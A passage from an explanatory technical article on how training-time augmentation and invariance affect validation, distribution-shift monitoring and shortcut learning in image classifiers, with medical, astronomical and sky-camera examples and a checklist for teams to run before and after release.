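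Even validation on real images can be unreliable if the images come from too few conditions. One of Waqas's networks, trained with rotations of up to 180 degrees and brightness changes of up to 50%, scored 90.6% on five validation nights but 81.2% on six test nights, and only 42.0% on 19 December, when the Moon was full. A third network, trained with added blur, noise and random patches, scored only slightly higher overall, at 81.6%. Changing the brightness of a whole frame doesn't reproduce the uneven glare that a bright Moon may cause. Some of the apparent errors on 19 December were probably correct predictions, because the whole night was labelled cloudy although the sky seems to have cleared several times.

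Testing on independent outside data would expose this problem, but most studies don't do it. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. They could confirm such a test in only 173 (24.5%).

If a model has high accuracy on augmented validation pictures but low accuracy on labelled pictures from the actual site, the augmented pictures are probably a poor stand-in for the site's. If the site has supplied pictures but no labels yet, a team can train a classifier to distinguish them from the augmented ones. Accuracy near chance suggests that the augmented pictures look like the site's. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be detecting small differences in noise that don't affect the diagnosis, but it is a reason to check how the pictures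 differ before relying on the validation score.

### When a monitor relies on invariant features

After a model is released, a hospital may run a monitor, a program that compares recent pictures with reference pictures and raises an alarm if they differ. Comparing millions of pixel values directly is difficult, so many monitors instead compare the model's outputs or internal features, written $h(x)$ for a picture $x$. Suppose a new scanner changes each picture $x$ to $t(x)$, and training with augmentation has made $h(t(x))=h(x)$. The features then have the same distribution before and after the change, so a monitor that uses only $h$ cannot detect the new scanner, however many pictures it receives.

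The lack of an alarm is correct if the features still relate to the diagnosis in the same way. In the notation used earlier, with $p$ for the reference data and $q$ for the data in use, this means $q(y\mid h)=p(y\mid h)$. The images have changed, but the model gives the same answers and is correct as often as before, so an alarm would only waste the staff's time. The danger is that the features keep the same distribution, $q(h)=p(h)$, but now go with different diagnoses, $q(y\mid h)\neq p(y\mid h)$.

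This could plausibly happen with galaxies. Suppose a network has been trained on randomly blurred copies of galaxy images, and its features no longer encode how sharp an image is. A new survey covers more distant galaxies, which include more disks, but its images are blurrier, so more of the disks are hidden.

| Out of 100 galaxies | Old survey | New survey |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies that the network calls smooth | 45 | 30 |
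| Disks that the network calls smooth | 5 | 20 |
| Disks that the network calls disks | 50 | 50 |
| All galaxies that the network calls smooth | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 80 |

The network classifies half of the galaxies as smooth in both surveys, so monitoring its outputs shows no change. Yet the share of its "smooth" classifications that are correct has dropped from 90% to 60%. A simple measurement of image sharpness would have changed at once, giving someone a reason to check the network's accuracy, though not proof that it had fallen.

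This argument has not been tested directly. Testing it would mean training the same network with and without one augmentation, then comparing how well monitors detect a scanner change that resembles the augmentation. Existing studies of monitors come close in several ways, but none makes this comparison.

The best evidence comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared two kinds of monitor on chest X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. Output monitors compare the distributions of the model's predicted probabilities. Feature monitors measure how far apart two sets of features are, using the same kernel distance that the galaxy researchers used as a penalty in domain adaptation. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, the output monitor detected the change in 25% of trials with 250 examinations. Feature monitors detected it in at least 80%, except when the features came from an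 untrained network. The output monitor detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, but it was better than feature monitors at detecting changes in how common a disease was.

Features from the diagnostic network often failed to reveal a change in the proportion of women. In one collection, where the proportion fell from 44% to 25%, this happened often even with large samples. Features from networks trained without labels revealed 85% of such changes with 250 pictures and all of them with 1,000. A network trained for a diagnosis seems to discard much of what the diagnosis doesn't need, as expected from the argument about invariance.

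The same result also counts against a strong version of the argument. Roschewitz and colleagues trained their label-free networks with SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns from augmented copies, and these networks were among the most sensitive monitors. Augmentation usually makes a network only partly invariant, so traces of the scanner can remain in its features. How well output monitors work also varies between tasks. In an earlier benchmark on diabetic eye disease, which Roschewitz and colleagues cite, output monitors were more accurate than the kernel distance.

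Augmentation for robustness deliberately tries to create cases where the inputs change but the simplified representation doesn't, and so does domain adaptation with the kernel penalty. *Half-KFN* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2024), which defends monitoring a classifier's outputs, concedes that such cases can be constructed but considers them very rare in practice unless somebody creates them on purpose. That may be true of an ordinary classifier, but if training has already made the distance between two sites' features small, measuring that distance again is a poor way to detect a shift between them.

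*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes the same tension between being robust to a change in the images and detecting it, and proposes a score that accounts for both. In tests with an ordinary ResNet-50, the best detector reached an AUROC of only 68% on ImageNet-C and 87% on ImageNet-R.

Some evidence suggests that training recipes also affect detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe, and then got slightly worse on average, though the decline varied greatly between detectors. Recipes such as CutMix and MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures, made familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. The tests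 measured whether detectors could recognise new kinds of object, which is a different problem from noticing a new scanner.

A related failure affects some novelty detectors, which learn to identify how a program has turned a familiar picture and treat a picture as novel if they can't. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) proves that this method fails if the familiar pictures already occur in every rotation and position. With four equally common orientations, the best a detector can do is give each a probability of 25%, on familiar and novel pictures alike, so it can't tell them apart.

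Measuring the raw pictures avoids the problem of invariant features, but it can still miss some shifts. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tests a model that estimates how probable a picture is. The model separated CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. For Gaussian blur, the AUROC averaged 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model usually rated blurred pictures as more probable than clean ones. At the strongest blur, it was 4%. An alarm for improbable pictures would miss nearly all of these, but one that also reacts to unusually probable pictures would catch most of them.

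### What invariance removes from medical images

Shortcuts in medical images often come from treatment. Many chest X-rays of a collapsed lung show a drain inserted to treat it, and a network that learns to recognise the drain will miss untreated patients. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, warn that random augmentation can hide important signs of disease without reliably targeting the shortcut. A black square placed at random may completely hide a small pocket of air but will rarely hide the whole of a long drain, so augmentation could make the network rely on the drain even more.

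Their own remedy first trains a "teacher" network on a small set of images, balanced so that the shortcut doesn't predict the disease. A second network then trains on the full biased collection, while a penalty keeps its predictions close to the teacher's, both at the output and at several intermediate layers. In many of their tests, the second network did about as well as one trained on data without the shortcut, including on data from other sources.

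A more forceful approach makes the features themselves carry no information about the suspected shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays when the patient's sex was a potential shortcut. In the adversarial version, a second classifier tries to predict the patient's sex from the features, and the main network trains to minimise

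$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sex}}$$

The minus sign rewards the main network for making the second classifier fail, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that reward. Other versions divide the features into two groups, one for the disease and one for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between the groups.

These methods improved accuracy when the misleading correlation in the training data was strong. They worked best when combined with rebalancing, which repeats pictures from the rare groups, and this was more robust than rebalancing alone. If a collection has 450 sick men, 50 healthy men, 50 sick women and 450 healthy women, guessing the disease from sex alone is right 90% of the time. Using each picture from the two small groups nine times brings this down to 50%. Müller and Berens also found that accuracy scores didn't reflect some differences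 in how thoroughly the methods separated the features, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is gone.

Invariance can also remove real clinical information. Boland and colleagues note that methods for separating features assume that the unwanted feature is unrelated to the task, which isn't always true. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of men and women, a disease affects 20% of the men and 10% of the women, and a scan gives no evidence either way. The best estimate is 20% for a man and 10% for a woman, but a model that can't use sex has to estimate 15% for both. If the clinic follows up everyone above 12%, it will unnecessarily call back women with such scans.

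A test in which the correlation reverses, like Müller and Berens's illustration, can't show this drawback, because a model scores better on it by ignoring sex. As with habitat in the wildlife photographs, whether to remove the feature depends on whether its link to the disease will hold where people use the model. To find out what a method has removed, a team can test the model separately on patients with and without the suspected shortcut and check the predicted risks within each group. If the shortcut is a chest drain, for instance, one group would be untreated patients whose X-rays show no drain.

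### Checks before and after release

The following checks cover all four problems. The first four belong before release.

1. Give every original picture an identifier for its patient, object or night, and let every copy inherit it. Split by that identifier, and augment only afterwards. Look for stray duplicates across the split as well. A comparison of file contents, like the audit of the eye photographs, finds exact copies but misses a rotated one, so compare each picture's features in all eight orientations too.
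2. Train a simple model on the metadata alone. Fit one version with only acquisition settings, such as scanner, date, exposure and field of view, and another with only properties of the patient or object. Keeping them apart avoids the ambiguity in Marinho's baseline. If the acquisition settings alone predict the label well, find out whether the pictures reveal them.
3. Black out the object, retrain, and test again. Use a mask of the same size for every picture, large enough for the largest object, because a mask drawn around each tumour would give away the tumour's size. A score well above guessing calls for an explanation, though it may be an innocent one, such as swelling around the tumour.
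4. Report accuracy for each hospital, camera or night, at the threshold that people will actually use. The average can hide a great deal. Waqas's final system, which combined three networks, scored 86.7% overall but 72.9% on its worst night.
5. After release, monitor the raw pictures as well as the model. Useful measurements include noise in blank regions, sharpness, brightness, picture size and file compression. React to changes in either direction.

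Roschewitz and colleagues detected shifts most reliably by combining the model's outputs with features from a network trained without labels. With 1,000 recent images, this combination detected nearly every kind of shift they tested in more than 80% of trials. Its false-alarm rate was about 5% on most datasets, so a hospital that runs the test weekly should expect two or three false alarms a year.

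They also propose a way to find the cause of an alarm. The program estimates from the model's outputs how common the disease now is, then picks a new set of reference pictures to match, for example one in which 30% of patients are ill instead of 10%. If the features no longer differ, the cause was a change in disease frequency; otherwise, the pictures themselves have changed. With 500 recent pictures (250 examinations for mammograms), the method correctly identified changes in disease frequency in 85% of trials and changes of scanner in 89%. It can't tell a new scanner from a new group of patients, which is another reason to keep metadata.

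None of these monitors can detect a changed relation between image and label if the pictures look the same as before. To detect such a change, someone has to label a random sample of recent pictures from time to time. With 200 pictures and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about two points, so the sample would clearly show a fall to 80% but not a fall to 88%.
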